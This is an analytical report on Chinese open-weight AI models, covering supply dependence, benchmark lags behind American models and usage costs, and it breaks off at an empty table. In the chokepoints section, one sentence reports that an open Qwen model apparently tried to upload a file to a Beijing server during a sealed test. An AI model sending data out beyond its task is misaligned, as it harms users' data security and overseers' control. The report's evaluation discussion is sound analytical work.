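# Chinese AI models near the frontier: cost, dependence on foreign suppliers, and government control

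## What are open-weight models, and what makes a country dependent on an AI supplier?

Since early 2025, a handful of Chinese companies have released AI models that trail the best American ones by months and usually cost less to use. In many cases, anyone can download them from public websites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers and sell access to them. The two arrangements carry different risks for a ministry or a bank in a third country, because a company that controls the servers can cut off access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". What a developer hands over when it releases a model partly determines how dependent a country is, and on whom.

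### Training, weights and inference

A large language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text or computer code. Its behaviour comes from a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model. In training, the model is given text with the next token (a word or part of a word) hidden and predicts what it is. The weights are then adjusted slightly to make the right token more likely. A large model trains on trillions of tokens. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives a figure of 36 trillion for a Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

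Post-training follows this first stage. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. This second stage alone can improve a model considerably. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI made its autumn 2026 flagship by giving its summer model, Kimi K3, substantially more post-training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Running the model to get answers is called inference. It requires the weights, suitable chips and some software, but not the training data or any contact with the developer.

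The files are large, though. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up about 550 gigabytes, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 2.8 terabytes. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. This design reduces computation much more than memory, because the next token may need any of the other parameters. An organisation that wants to run such a model therefore needs a cluster of AI chips, or at least a very well-equipped server.

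An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes these files for others to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the files to itself. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes degrees of openness between the two, and notes that many people reserve the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and training code. Few developers publish all of this. Chinese companies and newspapers mostly write "open source" where they mean open weights, as People's Daily explains. Someone who has only the weights can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own data) but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

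Licences also differ. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, released in December 2024, but released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which allows nearly anything. DeepSeek also uses the MIT licence for V4.1-Flash, while Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro. A developer that objects to how someone uses its weights can go to court, but it cannot delete the user's copy.

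### Three ways to use a model, and who can switch each off

Most people use a model through the developer's app or API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. If the weights are public, there are two other ways to use the model.

| Way of using the model | Who runs it | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|
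| The developer's app or API | The developer, on its own or rented servers | The developer, its cloud supplier, or a government with authority over either |
| Published weights on a third party's servers | A cloud or hosting company | The host, or a government with authority over it; the developer only through its licence |
| Published weights on the user's own servers | The user | Nobody from a distance, as long as the hardware keeps working |

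A supplier can switch off an API model without any hostile intent. When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026, it retired the older V4-Flash and announced that from 14 September every request for V4-Pro, its larger model, would go to V4.1-Flash instead. The company reported that the new model was better and cheaper, so most customers probably gained. But they had only four days' notice, and a firm that had spent weeks testing V4-Pro on its own documents would get answers from a different model. Anyone running downloaded V4 weights could keep using them. American APIs carry the same risk, and the disruption can be more severe. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide.

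Third-party hosting weakens the developer's control over customers because several companies can offer the same model. If one host raises its price or closes, the customer can switch to another. But each host is still subject to its own government, so a European company that runs a Chinese model on an American cloud is exposed to control by the US government instead of the Chinese government.

Running a model on one's own servers is the most demanding option for the user, although the software is fairly simple to set up. The instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish weights, consist of two commands, one to install a free program called vLLM and one to download the model and start it. The program then accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so applications that a company wrote for an OpenAI model may need only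 small changes. The hardware is harder to provide. In its launch notice, DeepSeek invites customers planning to deploy on 2,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, to get in touch. A single office would need far fewer, but a national service for millions of people could easily need that many.

### The Chinese developers and what they have released

Six companies matter most in this report. DeepSeek is a start-up from Hangzhou. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes GLM. MiniMax is another start-up, and ByteDance owns TikTok. These six are the best known, but Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models by late 2025.

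DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all published the weights of large models during 2026. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but now keeps its flagship closed. Meinhardt and colleagues list ByteDance among the large companies pursuing open models, but the public knows it mainly for products it runs itself, such as the Doubao chatbot.

The main releases since DeepSeek first drew the world's attention are these:

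- **January 2025:** DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.
- **June 2025:** Baidu, a search company whose chief executive had praised closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5.
- **April 2026:** DeepSeek released a preview of V4 with open weights. It can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books.
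- **June 2026:** Z.ai opened GLM-5.2, as Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, reported.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) ranked it as the largest open-weight model to that date.
- **September 2026:** DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash.
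- **October 2026:** MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash, a mid-sized model, on 23 October, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). The same day Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it put out the weights in early November.
- **November 2026:** Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without weights. A week later Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service. Its API was to follow after a safety assessment, and Z.ai planned to publish the weights "responsibly", with no date, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).
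- **December 2026:** MiniMax introduced M4, a 2.74-trillion-parameter model and its most capable so far.

Through 2025, Chinese companies moved towards openness in both weights and licences. The autumn of 2026 looks more mixed. Moonshot offered K3 only through its own service for eleven days before releasing the weights, a delay that hardly matters. GLM-5.4 matters more because its weights have no release date, and until they appear it is a closed model, whatever its maker intends. Alibaba also launched Qwen4-Max without open weights, although earlier Qwen flagships had them (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a shift away from openness, but they show that a country planning around Chinese open weights is relying on decisions that Chinese companies can reverse.

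### The layers of supply

The model is only one of several things a country needs to obtain in order to use AI. The bottom layer is chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. The United States has used this layer as an instrument of policy since October 2022, when it began restricting exports of the most powerful chips to China. The next layer is data centres and the cloud companies that rent them out. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Models are the layer above that, and the top layer is the applications people use, such as coding assistants or programs that sort insurance claims.

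Updates are easy to overlook as a source of dependence because they are not a separate product. A downloaded model keeps working, but it has no information about events after its training, and rival models overtake it within months. A company that built its tools around the open Qwen flagships can keep using the files it downloaded, but it can use the next flagship only by paying for Alibaba's API.

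A country can therefore depend on foreign suppliers for some layers of an AI system but not others. Suppose a health ministry runs Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own data centre on Nvidia chips. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can turn the system off. But the ministry still relies on Moonshot for a successor to the model, and on Nvidia, an American company subject to US export law, for more chips.

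### When dependence becomes strategic

Nearly every country imports most of its digital technology, and most of that is ordinary trade. Dependence on a foreign supplier becomes strategic when the product is important, the supplier can withdraw it quickly, and replacing it would take a long time.

*Importance* depends on what stops working when access is lost. Losing the system that finds flaws in a power company's software could be dangerous, whereas losing a chatbot that drafts press releases is a nuisance. The case for treating AI as strategic is still weakest on this test. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, but they call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate" because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings. They expect the exposure to grow as models improve.

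*Speed of withdrawal* varies widely between layers. A developer can close an API account in minutes, and Woodward and Rogoyski reckon that a producer state can withdraw access to a frontier model in days. A ban on chip exports works more slowly because it stops only new deliveries, and the chips already in the data centre keep running for years.

*Time to replace* depends on what counts as a replacement. Almost no state can train its own frontier model, and Woodward and Rogoyski say the cost of doing so grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If spare hardware is in place and a good enough open-weight model exists, the technical work of switching to somebody else's model could take days, though testing and security approval would probably take longer. Without the hardware, a country would have to wait for chips and a data centre, which can take years.

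The harm comes from the gap between the second test and the third, when the old supply has gone and the new one has not arrived. A user can lose access to an API overnight and still face only a short gap. With chips, a user has plenty of warning but may have no other supplier.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

The three tests describe how exposed a user is, but they don't explain why some suppliers' governments can exploit that exposure and others cannot. The standard explanation comes from work on finance and the internet by two political scientists, Farrell and Newman (2019). *Weaponized Interdependence* argues that globalisation does not scatter power, because networks tend to grow unevenly. Newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use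 it, can then turn the hub against others. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard can observe every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Farrell and Newman's main financial example is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to move money. Hardly any bank can do international business without it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records and used them to trace terrorist funds, which is an example of the panopticon. SWIFT also served as a chokepoint in 2012, when it disconnected Iranian banks under American pressure and a European Union ban, and Iran lost much of its ability to get paid for exports. Their paper opens with the events of 2018, when the United States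 left the nuclear agreement with Iran and re-imposed sanctions. Many of the penalties fell on foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States, and European governments that still supported the agreement could do little except protest.

An AI developer's API could serve as such a hub. Every question and uploaded document passes through the developer's servers, and a government with the right legal powers could demand the records or order the company to drop a customer. This applies equally to Chinese and American APIs. When users run published weights on their own machines, the traffic doesn't pass through the developer's servers, so both effects largely disappear at the model layer, though perhaps not entirely. According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in October 2026 that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed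 environment.

Users of open-weight models still depend on other hubs. Hugging Face is an American company, and an order from Washington could stop it from distributing Chinese weights, though it could not recall the copies people have already made. The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines this kind of power as a bargaining advantage over others within a "contained system", which limits it to systems they cannot easily leave. A capable model that anyone can copy lets users leave the API, but not the market for the chips the model runs on.

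## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

In the first half of 2026, the best Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones, according to the more careful estimates. When Kimi K3 came out in July, some commentators put the gap at weeks. The estimates differ mainly because people tested different skills and calculated the gap in different ways. Since October, the gap in test scores has grown again.

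### Turning scores into months

An analyst computes a lag by finding the first American model to reach a Chinese model's score and counting the months between the two releases. In practice, there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score to count from.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was nearly seven months behind the American frontier, by an estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, calculates this index by combining many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so American models probably reached Kimi K2.6's level before then. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, more than eight months before Kimi K2.6, scored slightly lower, at 150.0. The estimate assumes that the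 American frontier rose in a straight line between those two models, which puts it at 151.6 in late September 2025.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the anonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) describes these options but prefers to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. One unusual release moves a trend line only a little, but the line also takes time to reflect a real change of pace.

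None of these methods is precise to the month. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, or from slightly below GPT-5 to about the level of GPT-5.5 Pro, an American model released three days after Kimi K2.6. All the models on the scale probably share some of that error, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the interval suggests. Even so, a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

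The most frequently quoted figures are averages from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in those years was American. Epoch also compared open-weight models with closed ones, using scores up to May 2026, and found an average lag of four months since January. The two comparisons were nearly equivalent in that period because Kimi K2.6 was both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one in Epoch's table. The lag therefore probably shrank between 2025 and the spring of 2026. However, four months is shorter than any of the lags given above for Kimi K2.6, and a different counting rule may account for part of the change.

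All these figures measure how long ago American labs reached the level Chinese labs are at now. Analysts can only forecast how long Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model. That time will equal the current lag if both sides improve at the same steady pace, but it will be longer if American labs have just made a sudden advance or Chinese labs improve more slowly.

Catching up can take longer than the calendar gap between models. In Epoch AI's spring data, open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the closed frontier, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. A lab four months behind by the calendar could therefore have eight months of work ahead of it. scaling01 forecast when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, a very strong model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The trend line for Chinese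 models as a group reaches its level in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in late December 2026, after a little under nine months. These dates rest on a converted score, since Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview only on its own version of the index.

### One scale for many tests

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare because some benchmarks are harder than others. Exam boards face the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and often use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), applied this method to AI, treating models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions.

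CAISI uses the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) are all unknown at the start, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce the record of which models solved which tasks. CAISI's record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) so that a field with several benchmarks would not dominate the result.

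CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale similar to chess ratings, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The gap of 460 points makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). If V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time.

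The same 460-point gap is more noticeable on hard tasks than on easy ones. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6 per cent of the time, a difference few users would notice. On tasks where V4 Pro succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58 per cent of the time. A test made up mostly of easy questions will therefore make two models look equal even when their abilities differ widely.

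The formula assumes that a model has one general ability, which is only roughly true. In three mathematics contests, V4 Pro was never more than three percentage points behind GPT-5.5. On CAISI's hacking challenges, it solved an estimated 32 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. A single lag in months averages over fields where Chinese models have nearly caught up and fields where they are well behind.

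Epoch's index applies the same theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. As scaling01 explains, Epoch estimates the ability a model needs to score 50 per cent on each benchmark and how steeply scores rise as ability increases. Epoch can give a model an index score without having its results on every benchmark.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight?

On 1 May 2026 CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. It was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, and cheaper to run than the nearest American equivalent on most tests. DeepSeek's technical report had put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months older. The two results could differ without either organization being dishonest, because DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report and CAISI used several that DeepSeek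 had left out, including two whose tasks are not public.

Two software tests show how much it matters whether a benchmark is public. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so developers can practise on similar tasks and its questions can end up in training data. PortBench is CAISI's unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
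|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

V4 Pro is 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, and 34 points behind on the private one. The gap may be smaller on the public test because it has become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. This explains the scores at least as well as DeepSeek having trained on the answers, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, drops slightly more than V4 Pro does, and Opus 4.6 also drops considerably. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, and that using one fixed set to compare models from different years is a mistake.

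Outsiders cannot check CAISI's result because nobody else can run PortBench, and CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

CAISI says it committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This rules out dropping the tests on which V4 Pro did well, but the set could still have happened to favour American models from the start. Two other facts support CAISI's estimate. It reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, so it was probably running the model correctly. V4 Pro was also as far behind on a private test that CAISI did not write, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of abstract puzzles, where it scored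 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. Eight months is a fair estimate for the skills CAISI chose, though someone who cares mostly about mathematics would get a shorter lag from the same data.

### Votes and percentages

Two weeks before CAISI's report, by contrast, Stanford University wrote in its annual AI Index that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026 (as reported by Business Today, 2026). Stanford also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch's index showed American models ahead throughout that period.

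Stanford's figure comes from a leaderboard of user preferences, which is a good guide to which chatbots people enjoy using but a poor guide to how models perform on difficult work. People type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and the votes produce a chess-style rating for each model. Voters tend to ask everyday questions that both models can handle, and they reward tone and layout as well as correctness. Few ask for a working port of a large program and then check it.

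The percentage is also misleading, because these ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage gap without changing the forecasts of which model beats which. Scores at the top are around 1,500, so a lead of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. Under the formula used for chess ratings, a model with that lead wins about 56 votes out of 100. This is a small advantage, but the leaderboard's questions leave little room for a large one.

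ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial company's research arm, put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record". China Daily is a state newspaper and may favour good news about China, but Bloomberg Intelligence also found that the gap was narrowing. Converting either percentage into months would require knowing how quickly American scores had been rising on the same tests.

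### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The gap looked smallest in the weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, had scored the best open-weight models at 44 points on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A month later, it scored Kimi K3 at 57 points, third in the world and slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

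On that index Fedasiuk was nearly right. The analyst scaling01 computed a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3 from the Artificial Analysis scores. But using a preliminary score on Epoch's index, scaling01 got 4.4 to 5.3 months, and 6.1 months from the trend lines. Artificial Analysis sets the weight of each test by hand, and by scaling01's count 58 per cent of the weight went to coding and agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools). Chinese labs had worked hard on those skills. Kimi K3 did worse on the difficult mathematics problems that count towards Epoch's index, where it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

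Moonshot's own results were even more flattering. Of the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, as scaling01 points out, and none tested cyber security, biology or chemistry. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *On Kimi K3*) also thought the benchmarks overstated how good the model was in practice. He guessed it was at least four months behind, and most likely six.

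In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, compared the training of such models to schools that teach pupils to pass tests. She was referring to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Her comparison is plausible, though American labs also train their models partly to score well on benchmarks.

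Governments care most about the lag in cyber security, and they have tested it more thoroughly there than in most other fields. The fullest comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which requires many steps in the right order, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. It had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warns, however, that the results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made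 in April.

A first indication came on 23 July, when the British and American institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these main results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | Well above Kimi K3 |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model took full control | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
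| Steps completed in the simulated network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 easily distinguished itself from the previous best open-weight model but was still clearly behind the leading American models, which could do something K3 could not. Woodward and Rogoyski say the remaining gap is real but narrowing.

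The institutes described the assessment as preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them. The simulated network had no defenders, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company.

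Before Kimi K3 appeared, public figures had estimated longer lags. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In June David Sacks, the former chief White House adviser on AI, put the general American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Neither man is neutral, and Axios gives no method for either estimate. But Amodei's is consistent with the joint assessment, which found the largest gap at the most dangerous end of the scale.

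### After the American releases of autumn 2026

Between September and early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models. The Artificial Analysis index is the best measure of how these releases changed the gap, although the company rebuilt the index midway through the period. The December figures come from *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's essay on why American models are ahead again.

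| Date in 2026 | Index version | Leading Chinese open-weight model | Score | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | 4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 | 44 | 16 |
| Mid-July | 4 | Kimi K3 | 57 | 3 |
| 23 October | 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 12 |
| Early December | 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 | 18 |

In late October, Moonshot AI's new model ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. Four days later, its distance from the leader had quadrupled because the index's tests had changed. In version 5, Artificial Analysis moved 60 per cent of the index to tests with private questions or hidden answers and added harder coding and science tasks. Chinese models also did worse in CAISI's results on tests they could not have seen.

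But the secrecy of the questions is probably not the whole explanation. Artificial Analysis also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work on which Kimi K3 had beaten Opus 4.8 in July. And the Chinese models did well on one of the new private tests, FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks from real software projects and judges whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 28 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5 (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*), while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7. On the whole index, though, V4.1-Flash had only 32 points. That tied it for first place among models whose weights anyone could already download, but it was 26 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and 4 points behind Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. No closer model was available to download until Moonshot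 published the weights for K3.1 Pro in early November.

The gap widened further between October and December, from 12 points to 18. The new tests do not explain this increase, since both figures come from version 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro gained one point, while the top score rose from 58 to 65 with the release of Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon followed at 62. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the highest-scoring Chinese model but had fallen to twelfth place, and the top ten were all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

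Part of the widening since July may be due to the timing of American releases. The analyst scaling01 argued that month that American labs were holding back their strongest models because they did not know what the government would let them release. If GPT-6 and the next version of Fable had been public, scaling01 wrote, nobody would have been talking about China catching up. The autumn results fit this argument. If it is right, the three-point gap in July understated the American lead because it left out progress the labs had already made.

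Release dates also distort the lag. If China's best model stays the same for two months, the lag grows by as much as two months, then falls on the day a better one appears. The July estimates for Kimi K3 date from the week of its launch, when the lag was at its lowest. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was six weeks old. A strong Chinese release in the new year could undo much of the recent change, just as Kimi K3 cut a 16-point gap to three points in July.

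The lag was about seven months from 2023 to 2025, shrank to perhaps five in July 2026, and has probably grown since. The growth is less clear in months than in points. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months in late November, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be above the range of most estimates from earlier in the year, but well below the 14 months that Epoch once measured.

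Each month of lag may also represent a larger gap in ability than it used to. thezvi wrote in July that Chinese labs were fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". According to 祁, the independent evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research was probably the main reason. METR's estimate is uncertain, and 祁 does not think there is enough evidence yet of a lasting American advantage in the speed of research. But if the estimate is right and other frontier labs have kept up with Anthropic, a model six months behind in late 2026 is about as far behind in ability as a model 11 months behind was before the acceleration.

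## How much cheaper are Chinese models, and why?

In 2026, Chinese models usually cost less to use than American models of similar ability, but how much less depended on the date and the kind of work. At the end of July, a typical benchmark task cost about three cents with DeepSeek's small model and five cents with its closest American rival. By mid-August, the American model was cheaper because DeepSeek had raised its prices.

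The cost of a model can mean three things. The training cost is what the developer spends before anyone can use the model. The list price is what the developer charges customers per million tokens. The cost per task is what a customer pays for a piece of work, which depends on both the list price and the number of tokens the model uses.

### The six-million-dollar training run

The best-known figure is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3 in its technical report on the model, published in December 2024. The company multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also left out salaries, data, the cost of buying a cluster of chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Many people still took it for the whole cost of catching up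 with OpenAI when R1 shook stock markets in January 2025.

The figure is out of date in any case. V4 Pro took roughly three times as much computation to train as V3, estimated by multiplying the parameters each model uses per token by the number of training tokens. V3 used 37 billion parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, and V4 Pro used 49 billion on 33 trillion.

Training costs affect prices only indirectly. Once a model is trained, the cost of producing another answer doesn't depend on how much the developer spent on training, and a company that hosts someone else's open weights pays none of the training cost.

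### From list prices to the cost of a job

List prices show the largest gaps. In August, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) noted that DeepSeek charged 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8, a discount of 99 per cent. But Opus 4.8 was a stronger model, and American companies also sell small, cheap ones. In April, the programmer Simon Willison compared the list prices of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, at $0.20 and $1.25. DeepSeek's model was still cheaper, but by only 30 per cent on input.

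Most developers also charge a third, much lower price for input that their servers have already read. An agent that is fixing a program sends the whole history of the job with every request, so nearly all of each request repeats the one before. The server can keep its intermediate results in a cache and skip most of the work. The cost of a job is therefore

new input × input price + cached input × cache price + output × output price.

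Take a job with a million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, at the prices CAISI used in its spring evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro:

| | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Job with nothing cached | Job with 98% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 | $1.91 | $0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | $0.98 | $0.31 |

V4 Pro costs almost twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini if all the text is new, and about 30 per cent less if 98 per cent of it is in the cache. The two cost the same when the cached share is about 89 per cent. The American model would have been cheaper for asking single questions about new documents, while the Chinese one would probably have been cheaper for running a long coding agent.

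CAISI's own tests gave a similarly mixed result. It compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that did about as well on public benchmarks without costing much more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks in the comparison, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. This makes the comparison fair on each task but ignores the money customers spend on failed attempts, which matters more when one model fails much more often than the other.

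The result was soon out of date. By the summer, DeepSeek had cut all three of V4 Pro's prices to exactly a quarter of their April level. At those prices, and with the same token counts, V4 Pro would have been 65 to 88 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks. DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

### Cost per task from June to the autumn

Artificial Analysis began publishing a cost per task in June 2026. This is the total cost of running a model through the tests in its Intelligence Index, including cached input, divided by the number of tasks. Unlike list prices, it reflects how much a model writes. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run* mistakenly gave three cents as the price of running the whole set of tests. That was the average for one task, and a full run costs hundreds of dollars.

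In the first results, V4 Pro cost 4 cents per task, GPT-5.5 cost 99 cents and Opus 4.8 cost $1.78, according to Artificial Analysis. These gaps of 25 and 45 times are the largest in any of the comparisons, but V4 Pro scored 44 on the index and the two American models scored 55 and 56. Comparing models with similar scores makes the gaps much smaller:

| Date in 2026 | Chinese model | Score | Cost per task | American model | Score | Cost per task |
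|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
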